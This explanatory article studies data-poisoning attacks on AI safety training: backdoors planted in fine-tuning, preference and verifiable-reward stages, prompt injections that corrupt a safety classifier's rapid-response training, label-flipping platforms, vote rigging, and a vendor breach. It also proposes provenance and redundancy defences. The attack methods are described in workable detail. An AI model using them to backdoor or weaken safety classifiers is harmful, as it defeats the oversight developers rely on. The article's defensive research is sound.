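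An attacker may need access to only one supplier. Developers often use the same preference dataset to fine-tune the chatbot on the preferred responses and to train the reward model on the complete pairs, so corrupting that dataset poisons both stages with the same trigger.

Using the same trigger in both stages seems to matter. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, as two attackers unaware of each other might, the triggers acted separately. In Llama 3 8B, with 45 corrupted refusals and about 425 corrupted DPO pairs, the DPO trigger lowered the average score given by a clean reward model from 1.1 to −5.2. The fine-tuning trigger lowered it only to 0.4, and using both triggers in one prompt lowered it no further than the DPO trigger alone. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect.

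### What clean training leaves behind

Sanderson and colleagues think that clean preference training deactivates the fine-tuning backdoor without removing it. The toy model shows how that could happen. Suppose fine-tuning leaves $a$ at 2 and $b$ at −5, so the model prefers to refuse a marked request only 5% of the time. Clean preference pairs contain no trigger, so they don't change $b$, but they may raise $a$ to 8. The model now prefers to refuse marked requests 95% of the time, although $b$, the adjustment for the trigger, is still −5.

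A deactivated backdoor may be hard to revive. In a three-stage experiment, a model went through poisoned fine-tuning, a clean round of DPO, and then RLHF with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor stayed largely suppressed. When the attacker poisoned the DPO stage instead, the backdoor persisted.

Clean preference training does not suppress every backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining data that taught a command-line agent to run a malicious command. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a task containing the trigger. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate for a 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The DPO pairs came from the same Anthropic collection that Sanderson and colleagues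 used. These pairs teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so they directly oppose a backdoor that makes it comply with such requests, but they have little bearing on a hidden command in an ordinary computing task.

Experiments that poison one training stage and keep the others clean can therefore give a developer false confidence. A developer who relied on them might accept a fine-tuning set with 90 bad refusals, because preference training would suppress the backdoor, and a preference set with 5% bad pairs, because RLHF had tolerated that many. Together, the two datasets could still produce a backdoored model. A better experiment would plant a known trigger in copies of both datasets and run the whole training process. That would measure how much poison the process tolerates, but it could not show whether the real data contain someone else's trigger.

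No other group appears to have published a replication of the sequential attack, which was tested on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The available evidence gives little reason to expect larger models to be safer. The smallest model was the only one that resisted the combined attack on RLHF, and Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

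### Training without preference labels

Sanderson and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards prevents this attack because it uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could flip. Instead, a program applies a fixed rule to each answer, for instance by checking a sum or running code against tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This argument depends on one trusted developer running the training. Untrusted participants who generate some of the answers, as in decentralised training, can still poison it.

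This argument is based on how the method works, not on an experiment, and it covers only preference labels. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 poisoned training prompts can plant a backdoor even when the rule that assigns rewards is sound.

Clean training on verifiable rewards also does not remove a backdoor that is already there. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a tool-using agent with a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that succeeded 99.7% of the time. After one pass of GRPO over 200 clean tasks, the agent's task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 99.7%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, and the agent could finish it while also doing what the attacker wanted.

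Verifiable rewards also suit arithmetic better than safety, since a program can check a sum far more easily than it can decide whether a chatbot should have refused a request. Safety training will therefore probably still need human judgments, or a model trained on them.

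## Can the training data of a safety classifier be poisoned?

An attacker can poison a safety classifier's training data, and may not need access to the labels to do it. Developers have to update the classifier as people invent new jailbreaks, and they can do this by training it on recent ones, so anyone who writes a jailbreak may be adding to the training data.

### Learning from a handful of attacks

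*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after seeing a few examples of it, because no defence had stopped every jailbreak by then. When a developer spots a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many variants of it aimed at other harmful goals, a step called proliferation. The developer then fine-tunes the classifier on these variants, labelled "unsafe", and a sample of ordinary user queries, labelled "safe".

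The researchers tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three chatbots, each guarded by Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average when the researchers trained the classifier on about 1,000 generated variants of each kind, compared with 12% when they only repeated the original examples. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

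Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier version of its classifiers. According to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), training on variants of the earlier half of the prompts cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deployment could take days.

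Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as part of Anthropic's production safeguards. Anthropic says only that it "can use" proliferation when a jailbreak appears. OpenAI describes a "rapid response loop" for the agent in its Atlas browser, but OpenAI's own automated testing found the attacks that prompted the update it reports, so an outsider would have less influence over that kind of loop.

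Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how such a system worked might design attacks to exploit it, and two years later Huang and colleagues did so.

### What eighteen submissions did

Huang and colleagues rebuilt the process with newer models, using Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini to write the variants. They started with 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three methods, and expanded them into the unsafe half of the 6,000 training examples. A 1% poisoning rate required 18 submissions, or 2% of the 900.

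Those 18 relied on prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat only as data. Each was still a working jailbreak, so it passed the check on incoming submissions. But when Gemini was supposed to write variants, it often followed the hidden instructions and produced harmless questions instead, which the system labelled "unsafe".

The attacker could choose which harmless requests the classifier would learn to block. These are the results for exam questions in a given format or subject, at the 1% rate:

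| Target of the attack | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% |
| JSON, a format for structured data | 100% |
| Plain text | 91% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these questions. The format attacks worked nearly as well on a different exam, so the classifier had learned to react to the layout regardless of subject. The multiple-choice attack also made the classifier block about 22% of questions in plain text, which an operator would probably notice. By contrast, an attack on coding tasks made the classifier block all of them and no ordinary user queries.

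Blocking ordinary queries in general took more poison. With 5% of the training set corrupted, the classifier blocked 39–50% of harmless queries in four test collections, compared with 0.8–3.2% for a clean one. (The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, up to 88% at a rate of 1%.)

### Why the wrong association forms

A classifier learns whatever features help it distinguish the safe and unsafe halves of its training data. Suppose that 60 of 6,000 training examples are harmless multiple-choice questions, all in the unsafe half. The classifier can match all 60 labels by treating the multiple-choice format as a sign of danger, which researchers call shortcut learning. The other 5,940 examples do little to discourage this, because none of them is a multiple-choice question. If the safe half also contained 60 such questions, the format would not help the classifier predict the label.

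A milder version of the same error can occur without an attacker. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on jailbreak variants, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably begun to block more biology overall, and expected adding harmless examples of advanced biology to correct this.

Label counts don't fully explain the results, however. In the attack on ordinary queries, at most 300 harmless queries carried the wrong label and 3,000 carried the right one, so a classifier that followed the majority would have blocked very few. Huang and colleagues chose the 300 to cover as many common phrases as possible, which would have spread their influence. The stopping rule may also have contributed, because training continued until the classifier agreed with at least 90% of the held-out labels for each jailbreak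 method, and some of those labels were poisoned too. A developer who takes validation data from the same submissions could unknowingly keep training until the attack works.

### Why over-blocking is a safety problem

If a classifier blocks too many harmless requests, its operator may raise the score required to block a request, and some real attacks will then get through.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5, and poisoning has raised the scores of harmless law questions to about 0.8. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.85 to let these questions through, jailbreaks on any subject that score between 0.5 and 0.85 will also get through. The operator could exempt law questions instead, but attackers would soon learn to phrase their requests as law questions. Removing the false labels would solve the problem, but the operator would first have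 to suspect that they exist.

Operators of deployed classifiers already face pressure to reduce false positives, even without poisoning. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% when refusals were counted as failures. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible", but that users might see more of them as it refined its classifiers against new threats.

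Anthropic then moved the boundary twice in two months. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described a retrained classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%.

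Anthropic did more than raise a threshold, and it checked that the new classifier still caught harmful requests. A smaller operator facing the same complaints might not have the time or staff to do that. Users cannot tell whether a classifier blocks their law questions because of a cautious policy or 60 false labels, and the operator may not be able to tell at first either.

The attack that Huang and colleagues used to let harmful requests through also needed only a 1% poisoning rate, and it worked on up to 96% of requests that mentioned the chosen subject.

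### Two defences against poisoned submissions

Huang and colleagues first tested a screening model that read every submitted jailbreak before Gemini wrote variants of it. It wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The false alarms matter little, since a classifier can learn a lot from a single example of each kind of jailbreak. The misses are more serious because, at that rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, or about 75 with the version of the attack aimed at coding tasks, which the screen missed 24% of the time.

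Cleaning suspicious submissions, which a developer might prefer because it would keep the jailbreaks, worked badly. The screening model deleted the entire text of 35% of the poisoned submissions it caught and left traces of the injected instructions in 56% of them.

The researchers' second defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore injected instructions. The share of professional-law questions blocked fell from 98% to 0%. This result is strong, but it comes from one target and from injections that the researchers wrote by hand and did not adapt to the defence. They note that other groups have already broken SecAlign and several detectors with stronger attacks, and they expect automated methods to find injections that work on any model used for this job.

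Huang and colleagues suggest that a specialised paraphrasing model might resist injection better than a leading general model but would probably write worse variants. Peng and colleagues had found that the quality of the variants matters, as moving from the weakest to the strongest writing model cut the success of later attacks by about 40%.

Neither defence checks whether the generated examples are labelled correctly. Most of the false labels in this attack were on questions that a capable model or a person could have recognised as harmless. The existing classifier is unsuitable for this check because it would also discard variants of the new jailbreaks that it had failed to catch.

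### Poisoned moderation data

Outsiders have fed misleading examples to spam and malware filters for years, and they have tried it on content moderation too. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes "Operation Google", a 2016 campaign by users of the forum 4chan against Perspective, Google's toxicity model. The users needed no access to Google's systems; they replaced racial slurs in their posts with the names of technology companies, including Google. The abuse would pass unless labellers marked those posts as toxic, in which case a model could learn to treat the companies' names as signs of abuse. Llama Guard 4 similarly learned to treat the word "ChatGPT" as a sign of a jailbreak.

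More recent experiments assume that attackers have greater access. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrupted 10% of a toxicity classifier's training data. The classifier then accepted 89% of toxic prompts containing a trigger, according to the paper's abstract, or 83%, according to its introduction. Huang and colleagues corrupted only a tenth as large a share, so the two results are weak evidence about which classifier is easier to poison.

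Tong and colleagues mostly studied a related kind of model, one that grades chatbots' answers, and found that attacks were much more effective when the attacker had more access. An attacker who could plant texts but not choose their labels inflated a chatbot's grade by about 20%. An attacker who fully controlled the texts, the labels and the choice of examples raised it from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Averaging the weights of separately trained graders brought the attack's success close to zero, even though the graders were backdoored.

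### From open classifiers to deployed ones

Llama Guard 4 is in production use, so the results of Huang and colleagues apply fairly directly to a company that fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples, half of them generated from outside submissions. They apply less directly to the largest developers. The researchers did not attack a live system. Before publishing, they told the companies they thought might be affected.

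Anthropic's production system differs from the one in the experiment. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. If poisoning made only the first stage flag too many harmless exchanges, the main effect would be extra computation. But if both stages trained on the same corrupted examples, they could make the same mistake. The training data are also mostly synthetic, written by models from a list of rules, so outsiders have fewer ways to poison them.

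Anthropic measured the system's 0.05% refusal rate in a trial on live traffic before letting the system block anything. Such a trial would immediately expose broad over-blocking, but it could miss a narrow attack. Blocking every request on a subject that accounts for one in 50,000 requests would raise the rate only to 0.052%.

Getting 18 submissions accepted could be harder as well. In 2025 Anthropic was paying $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. These are rare. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier classifier on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. However, Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks in its own traffic and on public forums, where an attacker might not need a universal one. It has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of any severity,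 which Anthropic says it reviews.

The best evidence on a classifier of the deployed type comes from a different attack, by an insider who can edit the training data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 mislabelled examples could plant a backdoor in an open model, whether it was trained on 8,000 examples or 33,000. On a classifier trained with Anthropic's internal data, 32 mislabelled examples worked in 67 of 100 test cases, and 128 worked in all 100.

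Neither poisoned version of the internal classifier did much worse on ordinary jailbreak tests, so those tests would probably not have stopped either version from being released. Bowers and colleagues ran each internal experiment only once and used fixed sets of attacks, and they acknowledge that human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed a weakness. They did not test whether a full review of the training data would have found the false labels. They advise AI companies to restrict which employees can access the data.

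## Who can change the labels, and what do records of origin prevent?

Bowers and colleagues studied an insider who could edit the training data directly, but many people handle a label before it reaches a training set. Suppose an AI company wants people to decide whether a chatbot should answer a question about which garden chemicals are dangerous to mix. Someone at the company writes the instructions. A data vendor sends the question to an annotator, who marks it "safe". The vendor stores and delivers the label, the company copies it into a dataset, and training software reads it. At each step somebody could change "safe" to "unsafe", and some of these people could change thousands of labels as easily as one.

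### From instruction to training run

Whoever controls the labeling instructions can affect the most labels. If an attacker adds a line telling annotators to treat every question about chemicals as unsafe, honest annotators will produce false labels. Asking several annotators about each example won't help, because they will all follow the same rule. When Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, it found that such rules can matter a great deal.

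A paid annotator can falsify only the examples they receive, but those may be enough to plant a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues planted a fully effective one in a small model with about 851 corrupted preference pairs, or 2% of the dataset. If fifty people had shared the labelling equally, each would have handled about that many pairs. The annotator would also need to get the trigger into the prompts, which is possible in jobs where annotators write their own, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. Someone who stole the annotator's password could do the same damage until the annotator noticed unfamiliar work in the account.

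The vendor's staff can alter labels from every annotator, and so can an intruder who can edit the vendor's database. They can also see the whole dataset, which lets them choose the examples that matter most, as the attacker in Shi and colleagues' experiment did. Anyone who can write to the AI company's own storage can do the same.

Language models now do much of the labelling. A model that has a backdoor, or that follows instructions hidden in the text it is labelling, can repeat an error across an entire dataset. Malicious code in the software that connects a developer to the model could also change labels before they reach the developer. Many developers use LiteLLM, an open-source library that passes requests to AI services and returns their answers. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, but the code they added stole passwords and keys, and nobody has reported that it changed any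 answers.

### A training platform that flips labels

Developers often train models with software or services that somebody else built. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies what a dishonest platform could do with a customer's preference data. The platform in the study uses a small classifier to find preference pairs on a topic the attacker has targeted. It swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of those pairs, then trains the reward model and the chatbot as usual.

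In the experiment, the customer wanted a chatbot that produced less hate speech, and the platform worked against that aim. The dataset had 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, about a quarter of which contained hate speech according to the platform's classifier. The researchers trained two small reward models and measured how often each preferred the right response on general test pairs:

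| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of the whole dataset | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| about 390 | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| about 770 | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| about 1,160 | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| about 1,550 | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The drops are modest, but the clean models were only about 16 points better than guessing, and most of the test pairs were probably unrelated to the target. The researchers then used the poisoned reward models to train three chatbots with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Scores generally fell, most clearly when the platform had flipped every hate-speech pair, though the largest chatbot showed a different pattern from the other two. The researchers did not count how many answers contained hate speech, so the study is weak evidence about how much harm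 such a platform would do to a current model.

Entezami and Naseh built a platform that flips labels after a customer uploads a dataset. The platform receives the complete dataset, so the attacker does not have to guess the other labels. It targets only customers with certain aims, so most users would find that it works properly. The customer's own copy still has the correct labels, so inspecting it would not reveal the change. No real platform is known to have behaved this way.

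### Votes from the public

Some developers also train chatbots on their users' upvotes and downvotes. Voters cannot write the chatbot's answers, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who gets around this limit by writing prompts that lead the chatbot to give a false answer about half the time. The attacker then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. The attack needs a mix of answers because the attacker can upvote the false answer only when the chatbot gives it, and training would have little to reinforce if the chatbot always did.

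The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single votes instead of pairs. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. In another test, training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose a false financial headline from 34% to 73%. As with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

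The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it still gave its old answers about the animal and the headlines. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 raised false answers only to 16%. Insecure code was the exception, since just 200 poisoned examples led the model to include the attacker's chosen flaw in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. If so, safety may resemble the code case, because a chatbot that refuses a harmful request could often answer it, though they did not test this.

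They also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO. They describe the effect as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at about 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers.

User votes can make a model worse even when nobody is cheating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot flatter its users, and later said that a new training signal based on user votes had probably contributed.

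Two studies of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on anonymous answers from two models, suggest how many votes an attacker might need. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from simulations that a few thousand dishonest votes could move a model up or down the site's rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds were enough when added to about 1.7 million real votes, because the attacker also voted in contests that did not include the favoured model. Chatbot Arena told the first group that it knew of no such attempts. Both studies concern a leaderboard, where rankings can change when two models are nearly tied, so the figures do not carry over to training. They do show that a large pool of votes offers little protection when the outcome depends on a narrow margin.

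### The Mercor breach

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, suffered the best-known breach of a data vendor in 2026. According to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta was also a customer.

The attack reached Mercor through two other pieces of software. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). This led to two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM dates them to March 24, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training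 secrets at risk* (2026) gives March 27, but the earlier date fits Mercor's account of when the intruder got in.

Mercor confirmed at the start of April that the attack had affected it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ had published samples of the company's data and claimed to have as much as four terabytes of it. Mercor reported its findings on June 25 in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) to the people affected and in a public update (2026).

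| Question | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the intruder have access? | from March 24 to 30 | no competing account |
| What did the intruder take? | data that included sensitive information on a small fraction of its nearly five million experts | up to four terabytes, including source code and a user database |
| Did customers' information leak? | yes, to a "very limited" extent | possibly labelling protocols and training strategies |
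| Did the intruder alter any labels? | no statement | no claim |

Nobody has shown that the intruder changed any labels. Everything confirmed, and everything Lapsus$ is known to have claimed, concerns copying data. But Mercor did not say in either of its June statements whether it had checked its labels for changes. It had no reason to do so in the notice, which was written for people whose personal information had leaked. Mercor did say that many customers use their own platforms, so an intruder in Mercor's systems would have needed further access to change labels stored on those platforms.

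Theft can still make a later attack easier. If the labelling protocols did leak, an attacker could learn from them which mistakes reviewers look for and which they let pass.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor in April and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cited Wired. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor faces at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, and denies the allegations.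 By July it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October.

LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions on March 25 and resumed only after a forensic audit led by the security company Mandiant, according to SANS, a security training organisation. In October attackers got in again by a different route. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second attack to a master key that had appeared in a public code repository in May. LiteLLM had removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malicious version stayed up for about two hours and received about 49,000 downloads.

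An auditor can check a software release by comparing it with the source code it should have come from. A data vendor can check labels the same way only if it has kept a copy of the originals that an intruder could not change.

### Known cases of deliberate mislabelling

Operators of spam filters have dealt with deliberate mislabelling for years. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who then led Google's research on online abuse, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to accept them. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this "model skewing" and says it was the most common kind of data poisoning his team observed. He also describes people reporting legitimate content as abuse to get it blocked.

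Ten years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown in an experiment that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. The attacker's messages were correctly labeled as spam, but they contained so many ordinary words that the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate email. A narrower version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving one particular message.

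Malware databases have a similar weakness, because many security companies learn from the same shared files. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2020 case in which someone generated many altered copies of a known piece of ransomware and uploaded them to a popular file-sharing service for virus researchers. Many of the copies did not run, but security products still classified them as the same ransomware. Labels can also spread from one company to another. In an experiment Reuters reported in 2015, the antivirus company Kaspersky declared ten harmless files malicious on such a service. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies had also marked them as dangerous.

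No one has publicly documented a case of deliberate corruption of a language model's safety labels. The closest is probably "Operation Google", the 4chan campaign against Google's toxicity model, which predated today's chatbots. This absence is some evidence that crude attacks are rare, since people would notice if a classifier suddenly blocked all questions about law. Attackers may also see little reason to corrupt labels when they can write a jailbreak without touching the training data.

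It is much weaker evidence about careful attacks. Google could see mass false reports arriving in bursts and spam reaching people's inboxes. A backdoor planted with 32 false labels would produce no such burst and have no visible effect until somebody used the trigger. A company that found one might not disclose it, and a company without reliable records might mistake the false labels for annotators' careless errors.

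### What a record of origin contains

Provenance is the record of who made a label, when, under which instructions, and what happened to it afterwards. For the question about garden chemicals, a useful record would contain the question, the label "safe", a code for the annotator, the time and the version of the instructions. The annotator then signs the record digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an intruder later changes "safe" to "unsafe", the signature no longer matches the record.

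The signature has to cover the text as well as the label, or an intruder could attach a genuine "safe" label to a different question. For a preference pair, it also has to cover the order of the responses, because swapping them has the same effect as flipping the label.

Security also depends on who holds the private keys. If the vendor's server signs labels for annotators who log in, an intruder who controls the server can sign any label in any annotator's name. Keeping each key on the annotator's own device is safer, but less convenient when the workforce changes every week.

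Signatures on individual labels can't reveal that some labels have disappeared. An attacker could delete the 50 correct labels on a subject and leave thousands of others, all validly signed. To prevent this, the company can store the records in a log that links each one to the one before. It uses a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th signed record, and $|$ means joining two pieces of text together, the log's hash at that point is

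$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,|\,r_i)$$

Each hash depends on every record up to that point. If someone changes or deletes record 300 in a log of 10,000, the hash at that point changes and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should also keep a copy of the latest one where the intruder cannot reach it, for example with the customer.

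When reviewers correct an annotator's honest mistake, they should add a new signed record and leave the old one in place. Changes to the instructions should be recorded the same way. If each label names the version of the instructions that applied, and each version names the person who approved it, the company can at least trace a malicious edit to a person and a date, and will know which labels to redo.

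These records work better when no single person can change everything. People who label examples should not be able to edit the instructions, people who train models should be able to read the dataset but not change it, and nobody who can change labels should control the log. Changes to the instructions affect the most labels, so they could require approval from two people. An attacker would then have to recruit an accomplice or steal a second account.

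Finally, someone has to confirm that the training data match the log. The company can compare a hash of the dataset it approved with a hash of the file the training software loads. This check would detect changes an intruder made to the file in storage, but it may not detect tampering by the platform that Entezami and Naseh imagined, which could receive the right file, report the right hash and then flip the labels. A customer who does not trust the platform would have to run the software on its own machines and check the examples just before the model learns from them, or train a second reward model with independent software and compare the two.

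### Tracing a bad decision

Suppose Huang and colleagues' poisoned classifier is in use and starts to block harmless questions about ChatGPT. The operator searches the training data for the word and finds about 60 harmless queries marked "unsafe". If the records show only that a language model generated those examples, the operator can't trace them any further. If each example is also linked to the jailbreak submission it came from, the operator can see that all 60 came from 18 submissions, find the accounts behind them, remove everything else those accounts sent and retrain.

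These links matter most where one decision produces many rows, as in Wu and Wei's policy-violation dataset. Without a link to the original item, someone who corrected a false label would have to search for its copies. Even with the links, someone must first notice the bad decision.

Even complete records leave several kinds of attack open, because a valid signature shows who made a label and cannot show that the label is right:

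| What the attacker does | What complete records would show |
|---|---|
| flips a label in storage | the signature does not match |
| deletes correct labels | the log's hash does not match |
| edits the instructions | who made the change and which labels it affected, but every label has a valid signature |
| steals an annotator's key | nothing wrong, unless the times or places look unusual |
| pays an annotator to lie | nothing wrong, but once someone discovers the lie, all of that person's labels are easy to find |
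| submits misleading texts from outside | nothing wrong, but the texts lead back to an account |

Records of origin are therefore good at stopping intruders from altering existing labels, and they make it much quicker to clean up after dishonest annotators. They do not replace checking the labels themselves.

The Mercor breach shows the risk of keeping such records. A detailed history of who labelled what contains personal information, and an attacker could use it to work out whom to bribe. A vendor can reduce the risk by using code numbers in the log and keeping the list of names in a separate system.

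### Official guidance

The most detailed government advice on these records is *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies CISA and NSA published in May 2025 with the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data came from in a signed log that allows additions but no changes, using hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and having people sign their revisions. It also calls for access controls and regular risk assessments. The advice is voluntary and covers all kinds of data. It would fit safety labels well, but a company that followed it fully could still have a dishonest annotator.

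NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also from 2025, is more useful for deciding what to defend against. It classifies attackers by what they control, including whether they can set the labels on the examples they add. A company could ask whether an attacker could set the label at each step it passes through. For datasets downloaded from the web, NIST recommends that publishers provide hashes and that users check them. This catches files changed after publication but not files poisoned before it.

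Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks, which manipulate training data. Article 10 adds data governance requirements that cover where the data came from and how people labelled it, but neither article prescribes signatures or hashes.

An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A chatbot's safety classifier is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 will usually apply to it only when it is part of a high-risk system.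 Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity, but the article that imposes it does not mention training labels.

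## How much protection does redundancy give?

Developers can add redundancy by having several people label each example and taking the majority label, or by training several models on separate parts of the data and taking the majority prediction. Majority labelling can remove nearly all the false labels from a few dishonest annotators, provided those annotators cannot choose which examples they label or act through a shared source. Combining models gives a stronger guarantee but needs more labels than many small safety datasets contain.

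### Three labels instead of one

Suppose 5% of annotators are corrupt and always give the wrong label, honest annotators never do, and the company assigns examples at random. With one annotator per example, 5% of the labels are wrong. With three, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are corrupt. If $p$ is the corrupt share, this happens with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which is about 0.7% when $p$ is 0.05. With five annotators, at least three must be corrupt, and the rate falls to 0.12%.

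| Annotators per example | Wrong labels | Among 500 examples | Among 8,000 | Among 33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25 | 400 | 1,650 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 58 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.6 | 9 | 38 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The two larger sizes match the datasets in which Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 32 false labels. In the worst case, where every false label falls on an example containing the trigger, five annotators per example would keep the number of false labels below 32 in the smaller dataset, but the larger one would need seven.

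Small sets are cheap to label many times. Labeling 500 examples five times each takes 2,500 labels, and Google's advertisement classifier once used 40 times that many crowd labels. Experts cost more than crowd workers, but a company that relies on a few hundred labels can probably afford to have several experts check each one.

### When annotators are not independent

These figures assume that examples are assigned at random, so corrupt annotators rarely label the same one. If they can choose what to label, extra labels may help them. Suppose 100 annotators, five of them corrupt, share the labeling of 500 examples equally. With one label per example, each person labels five, so the corrupt annotators can falsify 25. With three labels per example, each person labels 15, which gives the corrupt group 75 labels. Two labels are enough to win a vote, so the group can falsify 37 examples. With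 five labels per example, it can falsify 41.

Random assignment prevents this, but it does not help if the three labels have one origin. If two annotators copy the third, the majority is wrong 5% of the time again, and if one vendor supplies all three labels, an intruder there can change them all at once. Even if only a fifth of the examples have copied labels, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.7%, or about 1.6%, more than twice the rate for independent labels. A company can reduce the risk by hiding annotators' answers from one another and giving the second and third labels to different vendors.

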